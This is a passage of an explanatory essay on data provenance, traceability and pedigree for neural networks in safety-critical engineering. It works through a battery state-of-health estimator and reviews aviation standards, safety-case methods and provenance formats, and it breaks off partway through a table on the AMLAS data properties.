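# Data provenance and traceability as an assurance requirement for neural networks in safety-critical engineering

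## Background: safety assurance, neural networks and battery health estimates

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Engineers want to use neural networks in aircraft, cars and other machines that can injure people when they fail, so somebody has to justify relying on them. Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Part of that work now concerns data provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, which people and equipment were involved, and every operation performed on it. Because data shapes what a network does, an engineer who vouches for the network should be able to say where the data came from, and someone else should be able to check.

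All this is easier to follow with a simple example component, a neural network that estimates battery wear.

### The battery and its state of health

A lithium-ion pack needs a controller, called the battery management system, because a cell outside its safe limits can overheat and catch fire. A typical controller reads voltage, current and temperature about 1,000 times a second, according to *How is your battery?*, an undated Volta Foundation article by Kai-Philipp Kairies of the battery-analytics company ACCURE. The controller uses these readings to calculate quantities that no sensor measures directly.

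State of charge is the charge now in the battery as a share of what it holds when full. State of health is the battery's present capacity as a share of a reference capacity, usually the one on the maker's data sheet. A cell rated at 2.0 ampere-hours (2 amperes for one hour) that can now hold only 1.6 has a state of health of 80 per cent, whether it is full or empty. End of life is the capacity at which engineers decide in advance to retire the battery, often 80 or 70 per cent of the reference. A cell at end of life still works, but no longer well enough for its intended use. Remaining useful life is the number of cycles, or the time, left before the battery reaches end of life. It is a forecast that depends on how people will use the battery and which end-of-life threshold they chose.

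State of health is easy but slow to measure in a laboratory. A technician charges the cell fully, discharges it at a known current to a set voltage, and adds up the charge that came out. A bus or an aircraft in service rarely makes a full, steady discharge, so its controller has to infer the capacity from the battery's ordinary use. The network here does this by taking in a stretch of voltage, current and temperature readings and putting out one number, the state of health.

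Kairies says the estimates that controllers make today are often less than perfect because on-board computing power is limited and comparable data is scarce. ACCURE sells a remedy, so this judgement calls for slight caution, but the details about the inputs are harder to dispute. A battery module may have two temperature sensors or eight. Some controllers pass on every thousandth reading, and others pass on a rolling average. One column labelled "current" may therefore contain individual readings while another contains averages.

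If the health estimate is too high, the controller overstates the remaining charge. For example, if the network puts the health of the cell with a true capacity of 1.6 ampere-hours at 90 per cent, the controller assumes a capacity of 1.8. It starts from full and subtracts the charge that flows out. After 1.2 ampere-hours, it shows 0.6 left when 0.4 remain. After 1.5, it shows 0.3 when 0.1 remain. A ten-point error in health has then become a threefold overestimate of the remaining charge, just when somebody is deciding whether to continue.

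If the estimate of battery health is too high, a driver can run out of charge before reaching the charger, at worst in a lane of moving traffic. Controllers also monitor voltage, so the gauge would more often drop suddenly near empty than give no warning at all. A late warning is little help in an electric aircraft, whose pilot relies on a reserve for a second approach or a diversion. Worn cells also tend to have higher internal resistance, so their voltage sags further under the heavy current needed to climb away from the runway. An estimate that is too low mostly costs money, through shorter flights and early replacements.

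### How conventional software earns confidence

Safety engineers begin with a hazard, such as an aircraft leaving the ground with less usable energy than its instruments show. They then derive a requirement on the whole system, perhaps that the displayed energy never exceeds the true energy by more than a stated margin. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) describes the usual two steps for refining such a requirement. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements state how, often in pseudo-code or formulae, in enough detail that a developer can turn each one into code without ambiguity. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, refinement likewise stops when the programmer should need no further information. Anyone can check code against a low-level requirement such as this one for a charge counter: every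 tenth of a second, multiply the measured current by 0.1 seconds and subtract the product from the stored charge.

Requirements traceability consists of documented links from each system requirement to the design, code and tests that meet it. A link can be as simple as a comment above a function with the requirement's number in it, an example given in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). NASA's Software Engineering Handbook shows a matrix that engineers fill in from left to right, starting with the requirement and adding each later product as they finish it, so that a reader can follow any row in both directions.

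Tracing requirements to code is worthwhile because it reveals gaps. Code that nobody can link to a requirement may be unnecessary, or may do something nobody wanted. A requirement that leads to no code was probably forgotten. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that a trace is not a formal justification, but they see part of its merit in the fact that writing it makes people think about one.

How much of this work engineers must do depends on the harm that a failure could cause. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel imagine a network that reads airport signs from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. If it only reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can see it anyway, they assign it level D, near the bottom of a scale from A to E. If the same network can trigger the brakes, the level rises to C. On a fully autonomous aircraft, it would need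 B or A.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. For conventional software, much of the evidence in a safety case consists of traces from hazards to code.

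### What changes when engineers fit a network to examples

A network has code too, but the code says almost nothing about batteries. It specifies layers of arithmetic: multiply the inputs by adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights, add up the results, apply a simple curve, and pass the answer to the next layer. Everything specific to batteries sits in the weights. To set them, engineers collect *n* examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is a stretch of readings from a cell and *y*ᵢ is the state of health that a technician measured for it. Write *h*(*x*; *w*) for the network's output under weights *w*. Training is then a search for weights that make a loss, a measure of total error, as small as possible. A common choice is the mean squared error:

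L(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) − *y*ᵢ)²

The engineers choose the layers, the loss and the examples, and an automatic procedure finds the weights. (The squared error may be a poor choice here, incidentally, since it counts an overestimate as no worse than an equal underestimate.)

With a neural network, engineers can still trace the system requirement to a high-level requirement on the estimate, but no further. No single weight implements "shall not overstate health", and nobody can say what any one of the thousands of weights is for. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that better paperwork would not help, because if engineers could break the task down into low-level requirements, they could program it by hand and would not need a network. This argument is convincing for recognising pedestrians but less so for batteries, where engineers have physical and electrical models to fall back on and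 a network may simply be cheaper or quicker to run. But if they choose a network, they still cannot trace the requirements to its weights.

Neural networks also deprive engineers of a way to check how thorough their tests are. With ordinary code, engineers measure coverage, which is how much of the program their tests have run. A branch that handles sub-zero temperatures runs only if a test supplies a sub-zero temperature, so low coverage shows that the tests have missed cases. In a neural network, every input passes through every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Full coverage of a network is therefore no evidence that the tests are thorough.

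In a short 2019 position paper, Banks and Ashmore examined which principles common to software safety standards still hold for machine learning. Engineers can still identify system-level safety requirements and demand more confidence where the risk is greater. They have much more trouble preserving the intent of a requirement through refinement, showing that the finished software satisfies it, and foreseeing what hazardous behaviour the software adds. These difficulties remain, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the international committee drafting ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aircraft, had no agreed guidance for levels A and B and expected a first release in mid-2026. The standard is still a draft, and the page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of that committee, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target.

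Engineers can end the trace at measured performance. Paterson and colleagues start from the hazard of a car missing a stop sign. They require the detector to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres, and translate that into a minimum of 0.90 on a standard score for detecting and locating objects in images. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach for a car that keeps to its lane. It starts from the area in which the car may safely drive and derives limits on how many lane markings the network may miss or falsely detect. A reviewer can examine the reason for each step, but the chain now ends in a score that depends on the data used to measure it.

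### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their examples into training, validation and test data. They fit the weights to the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as the number of layers, and use the test data to measure the finished model's performance. Training fits the weights to quirks of the training examples as well as to the real pattern, and if developers compare fifty candidates on the validation data, the best score is partly due to luck. A fair estimate of performance therefore requires data that played no part in either step. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during development, and it makes the test score too high. Paterson and colleagues guard against leakage with a further set of verification data. People independent of the developers collect and manage this set, and the model is not tested on it until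 the developers consider the model fit for release.

This discipline goes against an engineer's habits. Dmitriev and colleagues divided 500 simulated images of airport signs into 55 per cent for training, 15 for validation and 30 for testing. Their network scored above 99 per cent on the validation images and worse on the test images. They examined the failures, found too few examples of some conditions and some badly placed labels, corrected both, and retrained until the network passed. Fixing a fault and rerunning the test is good practice in software testing, but in statistical terms it turned the test images into a second validation set, so the final score, again above 99 per cent, probably overstates the network's performance. This did no harm in a demonstration for a low-risk function. For anything more serious, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for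 Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that developers must carefully control repeated use of the test set or lose their guarantees about performance on new data.

"Validation" means different things in machine learning and safety engineering. In machine learning it refers to choosing among settings, as above. In safety engineering, validation means checking that the requirements are right for the intended purpose, and verification means checking that the product meets them. Aravantinos and Diehl note in a footnote that the machine-learning terms are somewhat opposite to the safety ones.

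Battery health estimation shows why the difference between verification and validation matters. A team might require an average error below two percentage points and meet that target on both its validation data and its test data. In engineering terms, the team has verified that the network meets the requirement, but it has not validated the requirement, because nobody has checked whether a low average error is the right thing to require. It is the wrong requirement because an average can hide one cell whose health the network overstates by ten points, and that cell may be in the aircraft. No amount of validation data would reveal this mistake, since the mistake is in the requirement.

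### The conditions the data has to cover

A test score holds, at best, for conditions like those in the test data. Engineers therefore write down an operational design domain, the ranges of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also includes in the domain how often values occur within each range, and allows one range to depend on another. For the battery network, the domain might cover one type of cell, temperatures from −10 to 45 °C, states of health from 100 down to 70 per cent, and discharge currents up to a limit that is lower at low temperatures. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for defining the domain, on the grounds that developers have no further guidance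 on how to do so.

Once the domain is defined, an engineer can compare it with the data, provided that somebody recorded the conditions under which the data were produced. Such records are often missing. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that people easily lose track even of which version of a dataset they used to train a given network. They call the link from the dataset back to its sources, such as the calibration of the sensors, essential, but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

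For the battery network, an engineer could use that link to find out who discharged the cells, at what temperature and with which instruments, and whether anyone has altered the files since. The network's test score would be the same whether or not the engineer knew any of this, which leaves open the question of what knowing where the data came from adds to confidence in the network.

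## What provenance, traceability and pedigree mean, and how they are recorded

A dataset's provenance is its history. Its traceability is the ability to follow a value back to the instrument that produced it, and its pedigree is the trustworthiness of the laboratory it came from. Authors often use these words interchangeably, but a dataset from a trusted laboratory can still lack the records needed to trace its values to an instrument.

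### Three words for where data came from

The usual definition of provenance comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard *PROV-DM* (2013), which describes it as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. Because the definition includes influencing the data, the provenance of a discharge log covers anyone who converted its units or deleted a reading that looked wrong, as well as the technician who ran the test.

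Provenance is a kind of metadata (data about data), but not all metadata is provenance. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the size of an image as an example of metadata that is not provenance. Similarly, the number of rows in a discharge log is not provenance, but the fact that somebody removed forty rows in March is.

Data traceability is the ability to follow each item in a dataset back to its source and forward to the models and results that used it. EASA asks for this in its own wording. Traceability requires a provenance record and identifiers that connect the record to the data. A laboratory with a notebook entry for every test still cannot trace its data if nobody wrote the file names in the notebooks. Forward tracing matters when something goes wrong. If the laboratory learns in June that a current sensor has been faulty since March, it has to find every label calculated from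 the faulty readings and every network trained on those labels.

Pedigree is the standing that data has because of who produced it and how. W3C notes that people may trust figures from a respected independent body more than those from a lobby group, and an established software library more than a one-off program. Such judgements are reasonable, and often they are all an engineer has time for. But a famous laboratory can still upload the wrong file, and engineers cannot detect that mistake from the laboratory's name on the dataset.

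NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses "data pedigree" in a different sense, to mean the record of data from its source to the form that a modeller finally uses. This definition combines provenance and traceability. NASA adds that the record should ideally include the quality of the data at every stage.

### Properties that a good record does not supply

Data can have complete provenance and still lack accuracy, which NASA defines as closeness to the true value. Suppose a laboratory fully documents a current sensor, including its serial number, position and calibration certificate, but the sensor reads 2 per cent high. Every capacity calculated from the sensor is then 2 per cent too large, so a true health of 93.1 per cent appears as 94.9, which is dangerous because it overstates the health. Once somebody notices the fault, they can use the provenance record to find the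 affected readings and correct them by dividing by 1.02.

Conversely, a sound dataset can lose its records. Suppose a careful laboratory tested the right cells with good instruments, and years later a server failure destroyed its notes but not the readings. The readings are as accurate as before, but an engineer can no longer show that they are and has to rely on indirect evidence, such as checking that the charge going into each cell roughly equals the charge coming out, or retesting any cells still in storage.

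Integrity means that nobody has altered or corrupted data since a stated point, so integrity checks do not detect errors made before that point. If a technician saves the log of cell 6 under the name of cell 5 and then seals the file, every later integrity check will pass even though the file is mislabelled.

Representativeness is how closely the data matches the distribution of cases the system will meet in use. Readings taken only at 25 °C do not represent a fleet of buses in winter, even if they are accurate, intact and well documented. The bus operator's own service data might represent that fleet very well, despite having no record of which sensors filled which column.

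A result is reproducible if somebody else can follow the same procedure and obtain it again. Reproducibility is weak evidence of where a result came from. *Empty Intersection* (Jeon, 2026) examined a database from a working system and found a stored curve of 270 values that no instrument had measured, although every one could be regenerated exactly from constants in the program. Conversely, a real measurement from a battery ageing test cannot be repeated, because a cell ages only once. A reviewer can recompute a capacity from the stored readings, or put a similar cell through the same treatment, but cannot discharge the same cell in the same condition again.

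### One label from end to end

Each example for the battery network has a measured state of health as its label. The label below is invented, but the calculation is the usual one.

The technician charges the cell fully and discharges it at a steady 2 amperes. After 3,350 seconds the voltage reaches its lower limit and the test stops. The charge that came out is:

2 A × 3,350 s = 6,700 ampere-seconds, and 6,700 ÷ 3,600 = 1.861 Ah

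The state of health now depends on the reference capacity. The maker's data sheet gives a nominal 2.0 ampere-hours, but the laboratory measured only 1.95 when the cell was new:

1.861 ÷ 2.0 = 93.1 per cent

1.861 ÷ 1.95 = 95.4 per cent

Both figures are correct. The 2.4-point gap between them is larger than the two-point average error a team might set as its target, so a network trained on one kind of label and tested on the other could miss the target solely because the labels differ. The choice of reference also changes the capacity at which the cell reaches its end of life. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the laboratory retires the cell at 1.60 ampere-hours if it uses the nominal capacity and at 1.56 if it uses the measured one.

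A reviewer who wants to reproduce the label needs the facts in this table, whose entries are as illustrative as the numbers above.

| Fact | Illustrative entry | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the cell | Maker, model, chemistry, serial number 0417 | Ties the label to one physical object |
| Earlier life | 100 cycles, with their currents and temperatures; 30 days in storage | Allows somebody to age a similar cell in the same way |
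| Charge before the test | 1 A up to 4.2 V, held until the current fell to 50 mA; one hour's rest | Establishes that the discharge began from full |
| Discharge and stopping rule | Constant 2 A, stop at 2.75 V, reached after 3,350 s | A lower stopping voltage lets more charge out |
| Temperature | 25 °C chamber, sensor on the side of the cell | A cold cell delivers less charge |
| Instruments | Tester model, serial number and channel; date and result of last calibration | An error of 1 per cent in the current moves the label by 0.9 points |
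| Logging | One reading a second, not averaged; units; sign of the discharge current | A ten-second interval leaves up to 0.3 points in doubt |
| Raw readings | File name, version and hash | Confirms that the reviewer has the same readings |
| Processing | Rows removed and why; method of adding up the charge; software version; rounding | Another method can give another total |
| Reference capacity | 2.0 Ah from a named edition of the data sheet, or 1.95 Ah measured on a stated date | Moves the label by 2.4 points |
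| People and dates | Who tested, calculated and approved, and when | Shows whom to ask, and which calibration was in force |

The reviewer needs only the raw readings, the logging conventions, the processing steps and the reference capacity to redo the arithmetic. The other facts help the reviewer judge the measurement or repeat it on a similar cell. A measured reference capacity, such as the 1.95 here, needs its own full record because it also comes from a discharge test. If the laboratory ran that earlier test at 1 ampere instead of 2, the percentage reflects both wear in the cell and the change in test current.

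General-purpose lists of what to record can miss such things. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists the data provenance that developers should save, including the source, the collector and date, any rule for leaving data out, each preprocessing step with the person responsible, and who labelled what. The list is sensible but has no entry for an instrument's calibration or the reference behind a label, which in this example are the facts that can shift the answer most.

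### Entities, activities and agents

The table holds the facts but not the connections between them. W3C's data model for provenance, PROV, supplies these with three kinds of element. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a battery cell. An activity happens over a period of time, and uses entities or generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. In a simplified form of W3C's notation, the history of the label runs as follows:

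```
used(discharge test, cell 0417 after 100 cycles)
wasGeneratedBy(log file, discharge test)
used(calculation, log file)
used(calculation, reference capacity)
wasGeneratedBy(label, calculation)
wasDerivedFrom(label, log file)
wasAssociatedWith(discharge test, technician)
actedOnBehalfOf(technician, laboratory)
```

The cell appears as "cell 0417 after 100 cycles" because an entity's fixed aspects cannot change. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, where the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can count as two entities. This suits batteries well because a cell's capacity changes over its life.

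A reviewer starts from a result and traces it back through the record to its sources. In W3C's primer, a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She traces the chart to the regional totals behind it, then to the government dataset and the list of regions used to produce them. She also finds that Derek compiled the chart on behalf of a chart company. Somebody who doubts the 93.1 per cent could likewise trace it from the label to the calculation, the log and the technician. PROV can also record times and plans, where a plan is the procedure that people intended to follow. If the record includes the laboratory's written test procedure as a plan, a reviewer can compare it with what the technician did.

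W3C deliberately leaves open how anyone establishes that one entity derives from another, so a statement of derivation is an assertion by whoever wrote the record. A program may load a temperature column and ignore it, so a record that the calculation used the file does not prove that temperature affected the label. PROV is also general enough to describe cars and crime statistics, so it has no built-in field for a stopping voltage, and a record can follow PROV correctly while omitting most of the table above.

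PROV has nonetheless become the common basis for newer formats. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops shared standards for machine learning, adopted it in version 1.1 of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Publishers can use it to record the history of a whole dataset, a file or a single record. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, counts over 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on the sharing site Hugging Face alone. These datasets may still lack a processing history, because Croissant requires fields such as the creator and the date of publication but does not require a history of processing.

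### Hashes, manifests and data cards

Most developers record history with simpler tools, each covering part of it. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string has 64 characters, and changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string. If the laboratory publishes the hash of its log, a reviewer can recalculate it from a downloaded copy to check whether the copy is exact.

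The hash does not record who made the file, when, or from which cell. It still matches if the file was already wrong, or someone had deliberately corrupted it, before the laboratory hashed it. Saving the same readings in another format changes the hash.

Anyone who can change a file can usually also replace a hash stored next to it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research literature, describes a shift from editable logs to records that people can add to but not rewrite undetected. In one scheme, developers combine the hashes of their data, code and models into a single hash, the Merkle root, and store it in a ledger shared among many computers. Later tampering shows up as a mismatch with the stored root, but the scheme does not detect mistakes made before the hashing.

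A manifest lists the files that make up a dataset, so a reviewer can use it to detect a missing file, which the hash of a single log cannot show. A versioned manifest also has a number that goes up when the dataset changes. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends a three-part version number, such as 2.1.0, and strongly recommends a SHA-256 hash for each file. A reviewer can use these to tell that the log of cell 5 changed between two versions, but somebody has to write down that it changed because a technician had found two swapped channels.

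For datasets that keep growing, MLCommons advises publishers not to hash a file that is still receiving data, and not to change the version number just because more recent data of the same kind has been added. For share prices in yearly files, it recommends hashing the finished years but not the current one. This prevents new data from triggering false alarms when people download the files. But if a bus fleet sends in readings every day, the version number no longer identifies the data used for a particular network, so the developers have to freeze a copy and hash it.

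Even a completed hash field needs checking. In the opening example of the Croissant specification, the two values labelled SHA-256 have 32 characters each, half the proper length, so no file could match them. The example is only an illustration, but the same error in a real manifest would leave a reviewer unable to verify the files.

A data card, or datasheet, is a document that describes a dataset to the people who may use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2021 by analogy with the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet covers why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is and is not suitable for, and who maintains it. A battery laboratory would use the card to explain its charging procedure, stopping voltage and choice of reference capacity.

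Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026) point out in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* that cards describe a dataset as a whole and not the origin and changes of each item. A card may therefore list nominal capacity as the basis for all health figures, even though forty labels from a visiting student use measured capacity. Vonderhaar and colleagues propose storing a record inside each image file, where it is less likely to be lost than a separate document. They demonstrated this on a computer-generated picture of two dogs in a park, recording the text prompt and random seed that produced it. They entered the record by hand, and concede that even an automatic version may not be able to handle hundreds of thousands of images. An embedded record can also contain errors, and this one gives the name of the dog picture as "image_of_person".

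Some cards come closer to what engineers need. *FAIR^2 Drones* (2026), a proposal for wildlife footage, includes sensor calibration, the synchronisation of instruments and the origin of annotations, all in machine-readable form, which makes automatic checking possible. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) presents a standard for medical images with 21 such checks. One requires every annotation to identify the annotator and to give either a date or the tool.

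Muthu and Shalen scored four well-known public datasets on five items of provenance, and the average was 0.4 out of 5. They chose the items to match their own standard, so low scores were partly to be expected, but the items are ordinary: who made each annotation, with what qualifications, with what tool, when, and who reviewed it. They also converted part of one dataset to their format. It passes all 21 checks, even though the annotator is listed only as "Radiologist Panel" because the original publishers had removed the names. The entry is truthful, but it identifies nobody who could be asked about the annotations. Muthu and Shalen say that a bad dataset in their format is still bad, but that its faults are visible.

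In *SetGo*, Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer (2026) describe a comparable checker they built for scientific data at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It can record PROV entities, activities and agents, with a SHA-256 hash for each file, and it scores how easily others could find and reuse a dataset. In their demonstration, a climate dataset's score rises from 57 to 91 per cent after the user supplies a permanent identifier, a licence and a source. The source is given only as "ERA5 reanalysis (ECMWF)", the name of a widely used weather archive, which is useful but does not let a reviewer retrace any processing. The program requires a person to confirm such entries so that an AI agent filling in the form cannot invent them.

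### Specifying provenance and testing for it

Recording all this takes effort and computing time, and *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes provenance as underused in machine learning. One way to get developers to record it is to make it a requirement. Vonderhaar, Elvira and Ochoa (2026), in *Provenance as a Machine Learning Non–Functional Requirement*, start with qualities such as transparency, which customers ask for but which are hard to measure. Engineers call these non-functional requirements because they describe what a system should be like rather than what it should do. They propose turning a requirement such as "The model shall be transparent" into a requirement for provenance, and then into a list of specific items that the developers' software must save. A tester can then check whether the software saved them.

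In their paper on interpretability, Vonderhaar and colleagues tried this twice. In the first trial, they fitted a straight line to public example data and required the software to save the training data, test data, preprocessing steps and resulting formula. They then repeated the saved steps by hand in a spreadsheet, removing empty entries, rescaling the input and fitting the line again, and got the same formula. The second trial used a program that predicts whether somebody has a high income. It also required the software to save the chosen inputs and a set of counterfactual explanations, which are changes to a person's details that would have changed the prediction. Nobody could recreate this model's behaviour by hand, so the researchers used the saved material to map which inputs led to which predictions.

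The spreadsheet exercise is the better test because a missing step would probably have produced a different line. In the income trial, the software met the requirements as soon as the files existed, whether or not anyone understood the model better. Both trials were small, but they showed that the recording tool had no proper place for preprocessing steps. The researchers had to store these steps as model parameters, which they acknowledge is incorrect, and they found no other tool that could track everything they needed. This gap matters for a battery label because the preprocessing steps include the deleted rows and the method of adding up the charge.

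"Shall save the preprocessing steps" is also a weak requirement, because a developer can meet it by saving an incomplete record. The spreadsheet exercise suggests a stronger requirement for the battery data, which a laboratory with poor records would fail: a person from outside the laboratory shall recompute fifty randomly chosen labels from the record alone, each to within 0.1 percentage points. This is a data quality requirement, meaning a stated and checkable condition that data must meet.

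It also matters which data the requirement covers. The system that Jeon studied ran two automatic checks on its own work, and both reported a pass. Together they read 32 of the database's 194,620 rows, and the system itself had written all 32. Jeon had earlier recommended grading every row by how its value arose, such as measured, derived or interpolated. The recommended grades fitted 36.1 per cent of the rows, and one additional grade raised this to 98.4 per cent. The additional grade did not improve the evidence available to either check, because none of the 121,296 rows it covered was among the 32.

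Jeon also replayed the data through a gate that rejects any row without a known producer. It rejected 3,070 rows, but again none of the 32. The results changed only when Jeon restricted the checks to measured values. Both then went from "pass" to "undetermined", which was surely the right answer all along, because the database contained no measured values.

This is one anonymous system with two decisions, and Jeon was assessing their own recommendations, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the same arithmetic applies to any system. A battery developer could document 98 per cent of all labels and still have no record for the few cold, worn cells needed to judge whether the network is safe to use in winter. It would be better to require a complete record for every label in the test data, and to report coverage separately for each part of the operational design domain.

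The requirement should also define what a blank means. Jeon notes that users of an international code list for official statistics may assume that an observation with no status code is normal. If battery labels followed the same convention, users could take a missing record to mean that nothing was wrong. A developer can avoid this by recording "unknown" explicitly and keeping those labels out of the test data until somebody finds out where they came from.

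## Why the source of data bears on confidence in a model

The usual case for keeping such records is an argument in four steps:

1. Training data does for a neural network what detailed requirements do for ordinary software.
2. Engineers must be able to justify detailed requirements and trace them.
3. To judge whether data is fit for that role, engineers need facts about its origin.
4. Confidence in the network therefore depends partly on the provenance of its data.

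The argument mostly holds, but "partly" is too vague to show how large the effect is. The argument also covers only training data, although the need for provenance is greatest for test data.

### Training data as a form of requirement

Banks and Ashmore separate requirements for the learning algorithm, the program that finds the weights, from requirements for the behaviour of the trained network. Engineers can refine and test the learning algorithm like any other code, but they have no low-level requirements for the network's behaviour. Banks and Ashmore therefore propose treating the training data as "an abstract form" of those requirements. A low-level requirement specifies what the software must do in a given case. Similarly, a training example for the battery network gives the right answer, such as 93.1 per cent, for a particular stretch of voltage, current and temperature.

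Training examples are only partly like requirements. Unlike a requirement, which covers every case of some kind, an example covers only one. The network's behaviour between examples also depends on the learning algorithm and the network's structure, as Banks and Ashmore acknowledge, so two teams can start from the same examples and get different answers for a new cell. And a programmer has to obey a requirement, whereas training only reduces the total error and can leave a network wrong on examples it learned from. But the argument depends only on a weaker claim that is hard to deny, namely that different examples would produce different behaviour and no other document specifies that behaviour in comparable detail.

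If data takes the place of low-level requirements, engineers should check it just as carefully. The aircraft software standard DO-178C sets seven checks for these requirements, which Banks and Ashmore translate into nine areas where engineers need confidence in the training data.

| DO-178C check on low-level requirements | Corresponding areas of confidence in training data |
|---|---|
| Compliant with high-level requirements | Sufficient; covers abnormal as well as normal conditions |
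| Accurate and consistent | Correct in form and meaning; consistent with itself |
| Compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer |
| Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Conforming to standards | Conforming to standards |
| Traceable | Relates to the intent of the high-level requirement |
| Algorithmically correct | Relates to that intent; free of bias; correct in form and meaning |

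Banks and Ashmore list the source of the data separately from the nine, as a "meta-consideration", along with control of the data, the amount of preprocessing, and forensic auditability (the ability to reconstruct afterwards what happened to the data). They think such things add to confidence in the design without bearing directly on performance. The paper therefore supports the first step of the argument but does not fully support its conclusion.

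### Two meanings of "traceable"

Engineers must justify and trace the detailed requirements of conventional software, but "traceable" can take on a different meaning when applied to data. In DO-178C, it means that a low-level requirement is linked to the high-level requirement it serves. Banks and Ashmore keep this meaning when they ask whether the data relates to the intent of the high-level requirement. Tracing a label back to the instrument that produced it is a separate task. An engineer could show that every example in a dataset serves the requirement to estimate state of health, yet not know who measured any of them.

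A label is a measurement as well as a kind of requirement, so the case for tracing data needs more than the principle that requirements must be traceable. A programmer can check a rule for counting charge with a little physics, whoever wrote it, but physics alone cannot confirm that cell 0417 had a health of 93.1 per cent. That label is right only if the cell delivered a certain charge on a certain day, so an engineer has to justify the measurement in order to justify the label. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that engineers need facts about the data's origin.

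### What engineers can learn from the data alone

Engineers can check quite a lot about data without knowing its history. They can look for impossible voltages, duplicate rows, and nearly identical inputs with contradictory labels. Banks and Ashmore illustrate this with a fictional drone that lands on rough ground, where the usual undercarriage switch won't work. A neural network must use accelerations, airspeed and laser altimeter readings to classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. A very smooth landing in the wet can look like flight, because stray reflections cause false altimeter readings and the accelerometers register almost nothing. Statistical analysis may reveal such conflicts regardless of who recorded the data.

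In the same example, however, the recordings come from a light aircraft, not the drone, and a program uses them to generate a larger synthetic set. An engineer could not discover either fact from the acceleration data alone. Both matter because judging whether the synthetic landings serve the requirement takes detailed knowledge of the drone and the program, and the program may amplify any bias in the real landings. Banks and Ashmore also expect the real recordings to be correct if the people who made them followed a formal process under strong configuration control. Whether they did so is a fact about provenance, so the source of the data does support one of the nine areas.

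How people produce a label can matter as much as the instrument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Krause and colleagues of a model for eye disease. The researchers first used the majority vote of three retinal specialists as the label. When they switched to labels that the same specialists had settled by adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30 per cent. Someone with only one of the two label files could not have told which procedure had produced it.

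Fitness also depends on the intended use; the light-aircraft recordings, for example, might be ideal for a light aircraft. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) concludes from interviews with practitioners that data is fit for a particular purpose, such as training or validation, rather than of high quality in general. It also recommends treating provenance as first-class metadata. Interviews are better evidence of what practitioners trust than of what makes a system safe, but the point about purpose is right.

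Engineers don't always need to know where data came from, because they can sometimes repeat the measurement. For example, an expert can relabel a random sample of photographs, and if the new labels agree with the old ones, it hardly matters who made the old ones. But engineers can't repeat measurements of a battery cell as it ages, because each cell ages only once. In such cases, they have to rely on the record of how the original measurements were made.

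### How AMLAS brings data into the safety case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. Engineers have tried it on a wildfire alert system, emergency braking for pedestrians and a program that advises on sepsis treatment. It is voluntary guidance, although it partly overlaps with EASA's data objectives.

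A safety case in this style includes the claim that the data behind the network is sufficient. The team supports this claim by arguing first that its data requirements make it possible to build a network that meets its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues say "possible" because no dataset can guarantee a safe network. The team then argues that the data meets the data requirements in four respects. Relevance means that the data matches the equipment and surroundings in which the network will work. Completeness means that it covers the conditions the network will meet there. Accuracy concerns the measurements and labels, and balance means having enough examples of each kind.

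Paterson and colleagues work through all four in their stop-sign example. The last column below adds what a reviewer would need to know about where the images came from.

| Property | Requirement | What the team found and did | What the reviewer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's own camera and contain only signs found on UK roads | The camera was a different one with comparable performance; the images came from Germany, so the team removed irrelevant signs | Which camera took the images, and where |
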